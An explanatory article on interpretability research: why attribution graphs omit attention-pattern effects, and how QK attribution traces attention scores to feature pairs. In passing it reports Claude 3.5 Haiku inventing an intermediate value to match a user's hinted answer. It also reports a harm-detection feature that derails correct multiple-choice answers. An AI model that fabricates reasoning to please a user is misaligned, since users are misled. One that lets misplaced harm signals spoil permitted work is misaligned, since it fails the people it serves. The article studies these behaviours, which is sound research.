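# Why attribution graphs do not explain where attention heads attend

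## What does an attribution graph leave out, and why?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrives at one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for concepts active inside the model, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and its edges show how strongly each node raises or lowers others. The AI company Anthropic introduced these graphs in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

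Language models move information from one word to another through a mechanism called attention. An attribution graph shows what information moved, but not why it came from that word rather than another. The researchers who introduced attribution graphs acknowledged this gap from the start. It results from one choice in how the graphs are built.

### Inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. They operate on tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Attention layers, which carry information between positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each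 possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The standard way of taking a head apart comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who studied very small models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. For each query position i (the token the head attends from) and each key position j (the token it attends to), the head computes an attention score:

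s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

The softmax function then turns the scores into an attention pattern. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for one query position sum to one over all key positions:

A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

Finally, the head multiplies the residual stream at each key position by a second matrix, adds up the results using the pattern as weights, and writes the sum into the residual stream at the query position:

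h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV x(j)

(These formulas omit some details, such as a constant scaling factor and the treatment of word order.) The QK circuit produces the attention pattern, which determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, which uses W_OV, determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two are separable, so a researcher can work out what a head would copy from a given token without knowing when the head attends to it. Attribution graphs rely on this separation.

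### Building a graph

Neurons in MLP layers are poor units for an explanation because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs. Its units, called features, each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, is active on few inputs, and often has an interpretable meaning. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

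When the team swapped the transcoder into an 18-layer research model and let attention run as usual, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt they study, with two corrections. First, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. These additions appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no readable meaning and no incoming edges. Second, they run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators (the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer), and "freeze" both by inserting them as constants.

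The result reproduces the original output exactly on that one prompt, but it may use a different mechanism to do so. The authors compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

With the constants in place, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

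where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is a "virtual weight". The virtual weight is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, computed with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant while differentiating. In effect, w(s → t) adds up all the linear paths from source to target, both those that run straight along the residual stream and those that pass through the OV circuits of attention heads. The total input to a feature is then simply the sum of its incoming edges.

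A full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behavior explained by about a fifth.

### What freezing removes

A head's output is a product of two factors, the pattern and the copied values, and both depend on the residual stream. Suppose that a small change in some feature shifts the residual stream by δx. By the product rule of calculus, the head's output changes by

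δh(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV δx(j) + Σⱼ δA(i, j) W_OV x(j)

The first sum measures the effect of changes in what the head copies, with its attention pattern held fixed. The second measures the effect of changes in where the head attends, with the information at each position held fixed. Freezing the attention pattern sets δA to zero, which removes the second sum, so the graph contains only the first.

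A toy example shows that an attribution graph can leave out a large effect. A head has two key positions with scores of 2 and 0, which give them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head copies the value 1 from the first position and 0 from the second, so its output is 0.88. The entire score of 2 depends on one feature at the first position, which the OV circuit ignores. Deleting that feature would make the two scores equal and cut the output to 0.5, yet the feature's edge through this head has a weight of zero.

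An attribution graph leaves out the most about features at the query position. These features help set the attention scores, but the head copies information from them only when it attends to its own position. The graph therefore omits any effect they have in directing the head to another token. It also omits competition between tokens. The attention weights sum to one, so a feature that raises the score of one position reduces the weight on all the others.

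Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns to keep attribution well defined. In a linear system, the sources' contributions add up to the total, so each source's share is clear. An attention score can't be divided among single features this way, because it multiplies something at the query position by something at the key position, and neither produces a score alone. The softmax then makes every weight depend on the scores at all other positions. Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing as a standard way to split the work into two steps, first explaining the model's behavior given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. Their graphs cover the first step, and for the second they suggested attributing scores to pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed this idea four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and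 called it QK attribution.

### Where the explanation goes missing

On some prompts the first job is enough. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows the interesting intermediate step, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which in turn promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this by steering, which means scaling features up or down while the model runs. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

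Ameisen and colleagues present the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" as a failure of their method. The model continues with "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of repetition in small models, where it depends on what they named induction heads. An earlier head marks the "Sally" position with the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head matches the current token against that mark, attends to "Sally" and copies it. The key step is the matching, which happens in the QK circuit. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves this step out. It has direct edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit, which show only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a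 regression, since older methods could explain such cases.

Researchers can guess what the graph leaves out in the induction example, but this is harder in the second example. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature active on the tokens that follow "(B)", along with a direct path from the "B" token itself. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

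By searching manually, the team found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They conjectured a mechanism around these features, which Kamath and colleagues later spelled out in four steps:

1. The model copies the information "B" to the "1945" token.
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on that token.
3. At the final position, a feature for needing an answer interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so that a head attends to "1945" and copies the "B" information.
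4. This information leads later heads to attend to the "B" token itself.

The evidence supports only part of this account. *Circuit Tracing* reports that attention does control the answer, because freezing the attention patterns keeps the answer from changing. As expected, activating the three features on option C makes the model answer "C". But the authors did not know whether any particular head was responsible, whether the "correct answer" features acted on the key side of such a head, or whether "need answer" features existed at all. They also allowed for a parallel mechanism, in which the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared marker and uses it to get back to the letter.

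An undated LessWrong post, *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, gives another reason for caution about the conjecture. It argues that correct answer features cannot be the only mechanism, because a feature on one option can draw only on that option and the text before it, and for some questions this is not enough to tell whether the option is correct. If the question asks for the largest of several numbers, for example, the later options matter. The objection has little force against the World War II question, where 1945 is recognizably right as soon as it appears, but it is a reason not to generalize from that question.

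The third case is subtler because the graph looks successful. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows a sensible path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for outputting the right letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence on the output, even though the model has to take into account that the N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that the word matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns. I think this case is more worrying than the other two in one respect, because a reader who did not know about frozen attention could easily conclude that "National" plays no role.

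Pruning makes this kind of mistake easier to make. A feature that affects the output only by attracting or repelling attention has no edge through the head it influences, so pruning discards it.

Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they say that attention patterns were not the crux of the computation in their published case studies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also states in its limitations section that the graphs "often miss the interesting part of the computation", and it lists prompts whose answer is a copy of an earlier word among those where the method fails in practice.

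In a higher-stakes example from the same paper, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the value of 5·cos(23423), rounded down, and mentions an answer worked out by hand. The model cannot compute the cosine, so it works backwards from the user's answer and invents an intermediate value that leads to it. The graph shows this backward reasoning, but it does not show why the model attends to the user's hint. Lindsey and colleagues could only conjecture that features related to sycophancy or to the use of hints play a part.

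Neither paper reports how often attention turns out to be the crux. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the remaining failures also have other causes, including long prompts and large error nodes. The selection of cases also affects the general lessons drawn from the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues observe that pruned graphs often keep late-layer nodes only at the final position, which they think suggests that models fetch information early and then do most of the relevant computation there. They may be right, but pruning would also remove late-layer features at earlier positions that serve only to attract attention, and this would produce a similar pattern.

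### Why a good score is no reassurance

Ameisen and colleagues grade their graphs with two scores. The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that come from features or token embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight on edges into nodes that matter for the output. The stricter replacement score is the share of all path strength from the prompt to the output that runs through features without starting at an error node. On one sample prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

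Both scores measure how well the transcoder approximates the MLP layers. Neither measures influence through attention patterns, because the graph leaves that influence out. If a transcoder reconstructed every MLP output perfectly, all the error nodes would be zero and both scores would equal 1. Even then, the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt would not explain why attention heads attend to "Sally".

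Freezing attention patterns was still common in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoder graphs to study whether the open Qwen-3 models plan ahead, for instance by representing "accountant" before choosing between "a" and "an". They note that the effects they compute are exact only "conditional on the model's attention patterns" and normalization denominators, but that ignoring contributions to these quantities is often useful in practice. This seems reasonable for their question, since the planning features they study are active at the same position where the model chooses the article.

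*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a better way to train cross-layer transcoders and evaluated it with the same two scores. Averaged over 100 prompts, the method scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, the best of the four designs compared. To avoid trivial predictions, the researchers excluded prompts in which the correct next token had already appeared. That filter is sensible for their purpose, but it would remove both the "Aunt Sally" prompt and the World War II question, because their answers, "Sally" and "B", are already in the text.

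## How can an attention score be traced back to features?

In April 2025, a month after the attribution-graph papers, Anthropic's interpretability team published an informal update, *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reported that they could now study what information heads move and between which tokens. They thought the core remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do, and again used the multiple-choice question as their example.

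The team had already tried adding attention features to attribution graphs. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild activations from a few active features, on the outputs of attention layers. The new nodes showed the layer and position where attention acted. But they were less useful than the team had hoped, because readers could often guess them from the original graph, and they didn't show how attention patterns form.

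### QK diagonalization

To explain the patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they called QK diagonalization. A head computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at another, and the attention score is the dot product of the two. The method passes the query vectors through one encoder and the key vectors through a second, so that each side has its own numbered list of features. Only features with the same number interact. The reconstructed score is

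s(i, j) ≈ Σₘ uₘ(i) vₘ(j)

where uₘ(i) is the activation of query feature m at position i and vₘ(j) is the activation of key feature m at position j. A softmax turns these scores into a pattern. Training reduces the squared error between this pattern and the head's real one, while sparsity penalties keep most features inactive. If it worked, each numbered pair would be a small, readable rule about which tokens attend to which.

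The results were mixed. A head's score is already a sum of products, one for each coordinate of its query and key vectors, so a decomposition is useful only if it needs far fewer terms than that. The team mostly used rank-1 features, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, and struggled to bring the normalized squared error down to about 0.25 at a reasonable level of sparsity. In almost every variant, removing all but about a thousand induction features barely changed the error. When the team trained on all the heads of a layer together, the remaining features tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. Enlarging the dictionary did not help, although it normally does with autoencoders.

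The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and some covered much more than repeated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues found features for induction on surnames, on words for spatial directions, and on syllables in words that start with C or K. Induction may suit a design with fixed pairs because "the current token is X" has one natural partner, "the previous token was X". A head that matches many kinds of query with many kinds of key can't be split into such pairs. The team suspected that the problem was the architecture rather than the training, and moved on to high-rank features, in which each side of a pair is a matrix.

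### Writing a score as a sum over pairs

Three months later, Kamath and colleagues took a simpler route. They trained SAEs on the residual stream without regard to attention, and then let every feature at the query position interact with every feature at the key position. An SAE writes the residual stream at a position as a sum of active features plus two leftovers:

x(i) = Σₘ aₘ(i) fₘ + b + e(i)

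Here fₘ is the direction of feature m, aₘ(i) is its activation at position i, b is a bias vector that is the same everywhere, and e(i) is the error, meaning whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The attention score x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j) is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each residual stream when the other stays fixed. Substituting the sum on both sides and multiplying out therefore gives

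s(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ(i) aₙ(j) (fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ) + bias terms + error terms

A QK attribution expands the attention score into a double sum. Each term multiplies the activations of one query-side feature and one key-side feature by an interaction weight, fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ. This weight depends on the head and the two feature directions, and only the activations change with the prompt. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size and examine the largest. In models that normalize the residual stream before attention, the feature directions must first pass through a linearized version of that step. Models with rotary position embeddings also need an adjustment for token position.

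Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had written out the same double sum a year earlier, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and applied it to GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. In one of their prompts the word "WebM" appears twice, and an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M". The largest terms in that attention score paired a "Web" feature on the query side with a "previous token was Web" feature on the key side. The researchers also proposed first tracing an output back with the attention patterns fixed, then picking out the attention that matters, attributing its score to feature pairs, and repeating the process for the features in those pairs.

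In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) split the scores of individual GPT-2 Small heads in a similar way, using features they built from labelled prompts. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained separate query and key dictionaries for this purpose in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that others had used the strategy, and their main addition was a systematic way to connect the scores to an attribution graph.

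*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists the bias terms separately, and they have quite different effects. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature represents a tendency to attend to tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a head of this kind in GPT-2 Small, which attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias. A term that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every key position (leaving normalization aside). Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so even a large term of this kind has no effect on where the head attends.

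The error terms, like error nodes, have no readable meaning. If they dominate a score, the decomposition explains little, even though it is exact. One way to avoid this problem is to work without a trained dictionary, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does.

### A worked example

The "Aunt Sally" prompt illustrates the arithmetic, using invented numbers and setting the bias and error terms to zero. At the second "Aunt", a head could attend to "Sally". Two features are active at the query position: "current token is Aunt" (with an activation of 2) and "expects a name" (1). Two others are active on "Sally": "token after Aunt" (1.5) and "first name" (1). Pairing "current token is Aunt" with "token after Aunt" is the matching step of an induction head, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also describes in terms of features.

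| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Activations × interaction weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| current token is Aunt | token after Aunt | 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 | 3.6 |
| current token is Aunt | first name | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| expects a name | token after Aunt | 1 × 1.5 × 0 | 0 |
| expects a name | first name | 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score for "Sally" is 4.6, and most of it comes from the match between "Aunt" and "token after Aunt". Now suppose that the text also mentions someone called Bob. The "Bob" token has the "first name" feature at the same strength but not "token after Aunt", so its score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

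A(i, j) / A(i, k) = exp(s(i, j) − s(i, k))

The difference is 3.6, so "Sally" receives about 37 times as much attention as "Bob", or 97% of the attention the two share. Without the "token after Aunt" feature, both names would score 1.0 and each would get 50%.

The two "first name" terms make up more than a fifth of the score for "Sally", and one of them is the second-largest term in the list. But they raise the score for "Bob" by exactly the same amount, so they don't affect which of the two names gets more attention. They would matter in a comparison with a token such as "visiting", which is not a name. Whether a term helps explain the attention pattern therefore depends on the other tokens in the prompt, and the list of terms for "Sally" contains no information about them.

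### Competition between tokens

The same gap appears when the number of competing names changes. If the text contains twenty names like "Bob" instead of one, the score for "Sally" is still 4.6, with the same four terms, but "Sally" gets about 65% of the attention among the names instead of 97%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method gives attributions for every key position, including negative terms, so the necessary information is available. But in July 2025 they had no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone had to look for them by hand.

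For two rivals there is a neat solution, which is to attribute the difference between their scores:

s(i, j) − s(i, k) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK (x(j) − x(k))

The right-hand side has the same form as a single score, but with the difference between two residual streams on the key side. The same expansion therefore applies, and anything the two streams have in common cancels. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study why a GPT-2 Small head attends to one name rather than another, but divided the difference among model components, such as MLP layers and earlier heads, rather than features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda pointed out that the difference can also be divided among pairs of features.

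Makelov, Lange and Nanda also found an example of the "first name" terms in a real model. They studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In one late head that attends to names, nearly all the feature interactions were close to zero. The head inhibited attention to both names, so their identity did little to separate their scores. It apparently relied on a feature for the order of the names. Anyone who looked only at the score for "Mary" would have seen a clear negative term for her name and might have concluded that it made the head attend elsewhere.

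Real prompts have many rivals, and choosing one for comparison can hide the others. The softmax formula indicates what a fuller measure has to include. If a feature adds a small amount c(k) to the score of each key position k, the attention paid to position j changes by approximately

δA(i, j) ≈ A(i, j) [c(j) − Σₖ A(i, k) c(k)]

The sum in the brackets is the average contribution over all positions, weighted by the attention each position already receives. A contribution raises attention to position j only if it is above that average. This rule holds for small changes, but it may not hold when a whole feature is removed, which is often a large change.

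In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present a method for explaining the attention weight itself. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier model components, and each output into directions that the head's QK circuit reads. They then estimate how much each piece contributes to the weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients, which averages the effect over a path of gradual changes. Finally, they remove the highest-scoring pieces one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold, and take the removed pieces as the explanation.

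An earlier version of the method worked with scores before the softmax. On the name-completion task in Google's Gemma-2 2B, the new version reduced the average graph from 7,086 edges to 215. Some of that reduction comes from a second change, a more precise definition of the pieces, so it doesn't show how much the softmax alone matters. Franco and colleagues don't use SAE features. In an automated test, short descriptions reliably fit 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

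As of May 2026, Anthropic's own tools still did not fully explain where heads attend. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) presented an interface that computes QK attributions in real time for any pair of tokens, using a dictionary of 10 million features. They suggest that a head might implement a priority rule, such as attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B, just by giving A a higher score. But they had studied only one query-key pair at a time, so they wrote that logic based on competition among keys "would be invisible to us".

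### From scores to graph edges

A model has many heads, and a QK attribution explains one score in one of them. To use it on an attribution graph, a researcher needs to know which heads carried a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings. Take a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, one layer later. The loading of head h on the edge between them is

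loadingₕ(s → t) = aₛ aₜ (fₜᵀ W_OVʰ fₛ) Aₕ(i, j)

The part in parentheses measures how well the head's OV circuit converts the source direction into the target direction. The last factor is the head's attention weight, which connects QK attribution to the graph. Suppose the head in the invented example connects a "Sally" feature with activation 2 to a "say Sally" feature with activation 1, and its OV circuit contributes 0.5. The loading then equals the attention weight, which is 0.97 if "Sally" and "Bob" are the only tokens. Removing the "token after Aunt" feature would reduce the loading to 0.50.

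The formula works only if a single head carries the information from source to target. In the original attribution graphs, an edge could span many layers and combine paths through chains of heads. At each layer, information can pass through any head or bypass them all along the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer, so a gap of five layers allows 13⁵ or about 371,000 routes, without counting the different token positions a route might visit. One calculation gives the total weight of an edge, but dividing that total among the routes quickly becomes impractical, and cross-layer transcoders do not help.

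Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features between the attention layers as checkpoints, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. They experimented with three ways of doing so:

- replacing each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, a sparse substitute whose features move between positions
- training SAEs on the output of each attention layer and adding their features to a transcoder graph
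- training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers.

They chose residual-stream SAEs. With the other two, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

This choice gave access to attention but lost one of the main advantages of the March 2025 graphs, which is that transcoder features have linear inputs. As Ge and colleagues explain, the weight between an earlier feature and a transcoder feature is the same on every input, so a connection found on one prompt is likely to matter on others. Residual-stream SAEs leave the original MLP layers in place, and edges through those layers are gradients, which describe how a layer responds to small changes on that particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues accept that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or highly local.

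Checkpoints also do not show how many heads within a layer share an edge, and each head has its own scores to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a case in GPT-2 where more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the attribution, compared with five in a version of the model trained further to make its attention sparse.

### Why QK terms are not ordinary edges

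Unlike an ordinary edge, a QK term has two sources, and deleting either one removes the whole term. In the invented example, deleting "current token is Aunt" lowers the score by 3.8, and deleting "expects a name" lowers it by 0.8. Deleting the two key-side features one at a time lowers it by 3.6 and 1.0. The four effects sum to 9.2, twice the actual score, because each term is counted twice, once for its query-side feature and once for its key-side feature.

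A QK term also has a different target: it contributes to an attention score, which scales everything the head copies between two positions. The term therefore connects a pair of features to one edge or to many edges at once. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues keep QK terms out of the main diagram. A user selects an edge, sees which heads carried it, and opens a ranked list of feature pairs for each head.

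The list of feature pairs that contribute to an attention score can be very long. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. Adding up all the terms that involve a given feature shortens the list to one total per feature, but it hides which features interact.

Some evidence suggests that few feature pairs matter. Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries of 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features on each of three layers of GPT-2 Small, which gives about 69 million combinations across a layer's 12 heads. They then trained a mask to remove every combination not needed to reconstruct the attention pattern, which left between 25,000 and 51,000, less than 0.1%. The reconstructed patterns remained accurate, but many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret. The method also has to start with the full table of combinations,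 which could become a bottleneck in larger models.

Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries had an advantage over residual-stream SAEs because their features were trained to reproduce the attention pattern. Much of the variation in attention scores occurs among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero, so the dictionaries did not need to capture it. When Wynroe and Sharkey trained features to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get comparably good patterns.

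## What has QK attribution explained, and where does it stop?

Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to several prompts that the original attribution graphs had failed to explain, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they picked the important edges in the graph, used head loadings to identify the heads that carried them, and examined the feature pairs behind those heads' attention scores. They tested their explanations by steering features on the query or key side of those heads. Steering inside the QK circuit changes where a head attends without directly changing what it copies, so it tests the explanation of the attention pattern itself.

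### Induction

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". Two kinds of interaction drive these heads' attention scores. One favors any name, and the other favors names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token within the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The model no longer retrieved "Sally" from the text and predicted generic aunt names instead.

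Steering took a surprisingly large number of heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect a "hydra" effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. If they are right, head loadings from an undisturbed run will miss some of the heads that matter, because the backup heads don't attend to the token until an earlier head stops.

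Induction also depends on an earlier step, which records at the "Sally" token that "Aunt" came before it. Most of the edges between these two tokens connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", on the key side.

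This account leaves out word order, which Kamath and colleagues set aside. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to the nearest title, but the feature pairs would be the same for every pairing of name and title. A simpler head could attend from a name to its title by always attending to the previous token. I suspect that position largely determines where the head attends, but the list of feature pairs can't show whether it does.

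A variant of the prompt shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

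The weak cross terms show that the head's interactions can't be described by giving each query-side feature one strength and each key-side feature another, then multiplying the two. If they could, two strong matches would make the cross terms strong as well. The table of interactions must therefore have a rank of at least 2, meaning that it takes at least two such tables of products, added together, to build it. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since they saw several other interactions, including one between the query-side bias and general name features.

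### Antonyms and multiple choice

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that special heads turn a meaning into its opposite. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that a limited group of heads carries these edges. When they inhibited "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. These results explain why the heads attend to "petit" on this prompt, but the conversion from small to large takes place in the heads' OV circuits.

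In the World War II question, the heads behind the answer "B" attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Two components on the query side interact with these features. The bias gives the heads a standing tendency to attend to correct answers, and features for needing a multiple-choice answer strengthen that tendency when the prompt calls for one. Both parts of this match were only conjecture in *Circuit Tracing*.

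Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to the tokens of option A or C, and the model's answer changed to the option that received them.

It is less clear how the "correct answer" features become active on "1945". The graph suggests two sources: features on the same token that represent 1945 as the year the war ended, and "end of World War 2" features on the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the inputs from other tokens further because error nodes obscured them. They can therefore explain how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it recalls the relevant history and marks that option.

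### Attention to the wrong answer

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used the same mechanism to study a failure. They wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model usually still represented the right option as correct. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to that option, so the problem arose before a late layer could have reversed a correct choice.

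QK attribution pointed to a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selection heads, this feature on the query side interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 randomly chosen feature pairs. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and so did suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads.

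Competition between tokens complicates the explanation. Lowering the score of the right option changes the choice only if the score of the wrong option falls by less, so the "harm detection" features would need to act more strongly on the right option. One experiment fits this account: adding "harm detection" to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Suppressing it on the right option should also have helped, but did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm. They found that error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they have not fully characterized.

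In this study, the researchers could compare the same question with and without the harmful statement. With a single prompt, researchers have no such comparison to guide the manual search for inhibitory effects.

### Checking a statement without computing the answer

The most unexpected of the July 2025 results involved a yes-or-no question. When asked "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does this.

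Traced backwards from their answers, the two graphs differed at first. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature. One step further back, both graphs led to the "banana" token, where they reached a mixture of banana features and generic ones such as "nouns after descriptors". The exact mixture varied, but not in a way that explained why one prompt activated "plausible properties" and the other "discordant statements".

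Different heads carried the information on the two prompts. On the yellow prompt, "concordance heads" attended from the color to "banana", and on the red prompt, "discordance heads" did. QK attributions showed that the same feature pairs raised attention scores in one set of heads and lowered them in the other. The pattern was similar for "18+5=23?", which the model answers with "Yes", and the false version "18+6=23?", which it answers with "No".

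| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | banana | raised | lowered |
| red | banana | lowered | raised |
| numbers separated by 5 | 5 | raised | lowered |
| numbers separated by 6 or another wrong interval | – | not reported | not reported |
| numbers separated by 5 | 6 | lowered | raised |

Kamath and colleagues did not report the test in the row without results. Testing numbers separated by some other interval would show whether the heads check sums in general or whether fives are a special case.

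Once a head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns features of that token into "plausible property" features if it is a concordance head, or "discordant statement" features if it is a discordance head. The heads' weights, examined without a feature dictionary, also fit this account. The eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that similar content in the query and key raises the attention score.

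To test the circuit, Kamath and colleagues used the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate steering flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect.

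Changing the model's answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone.

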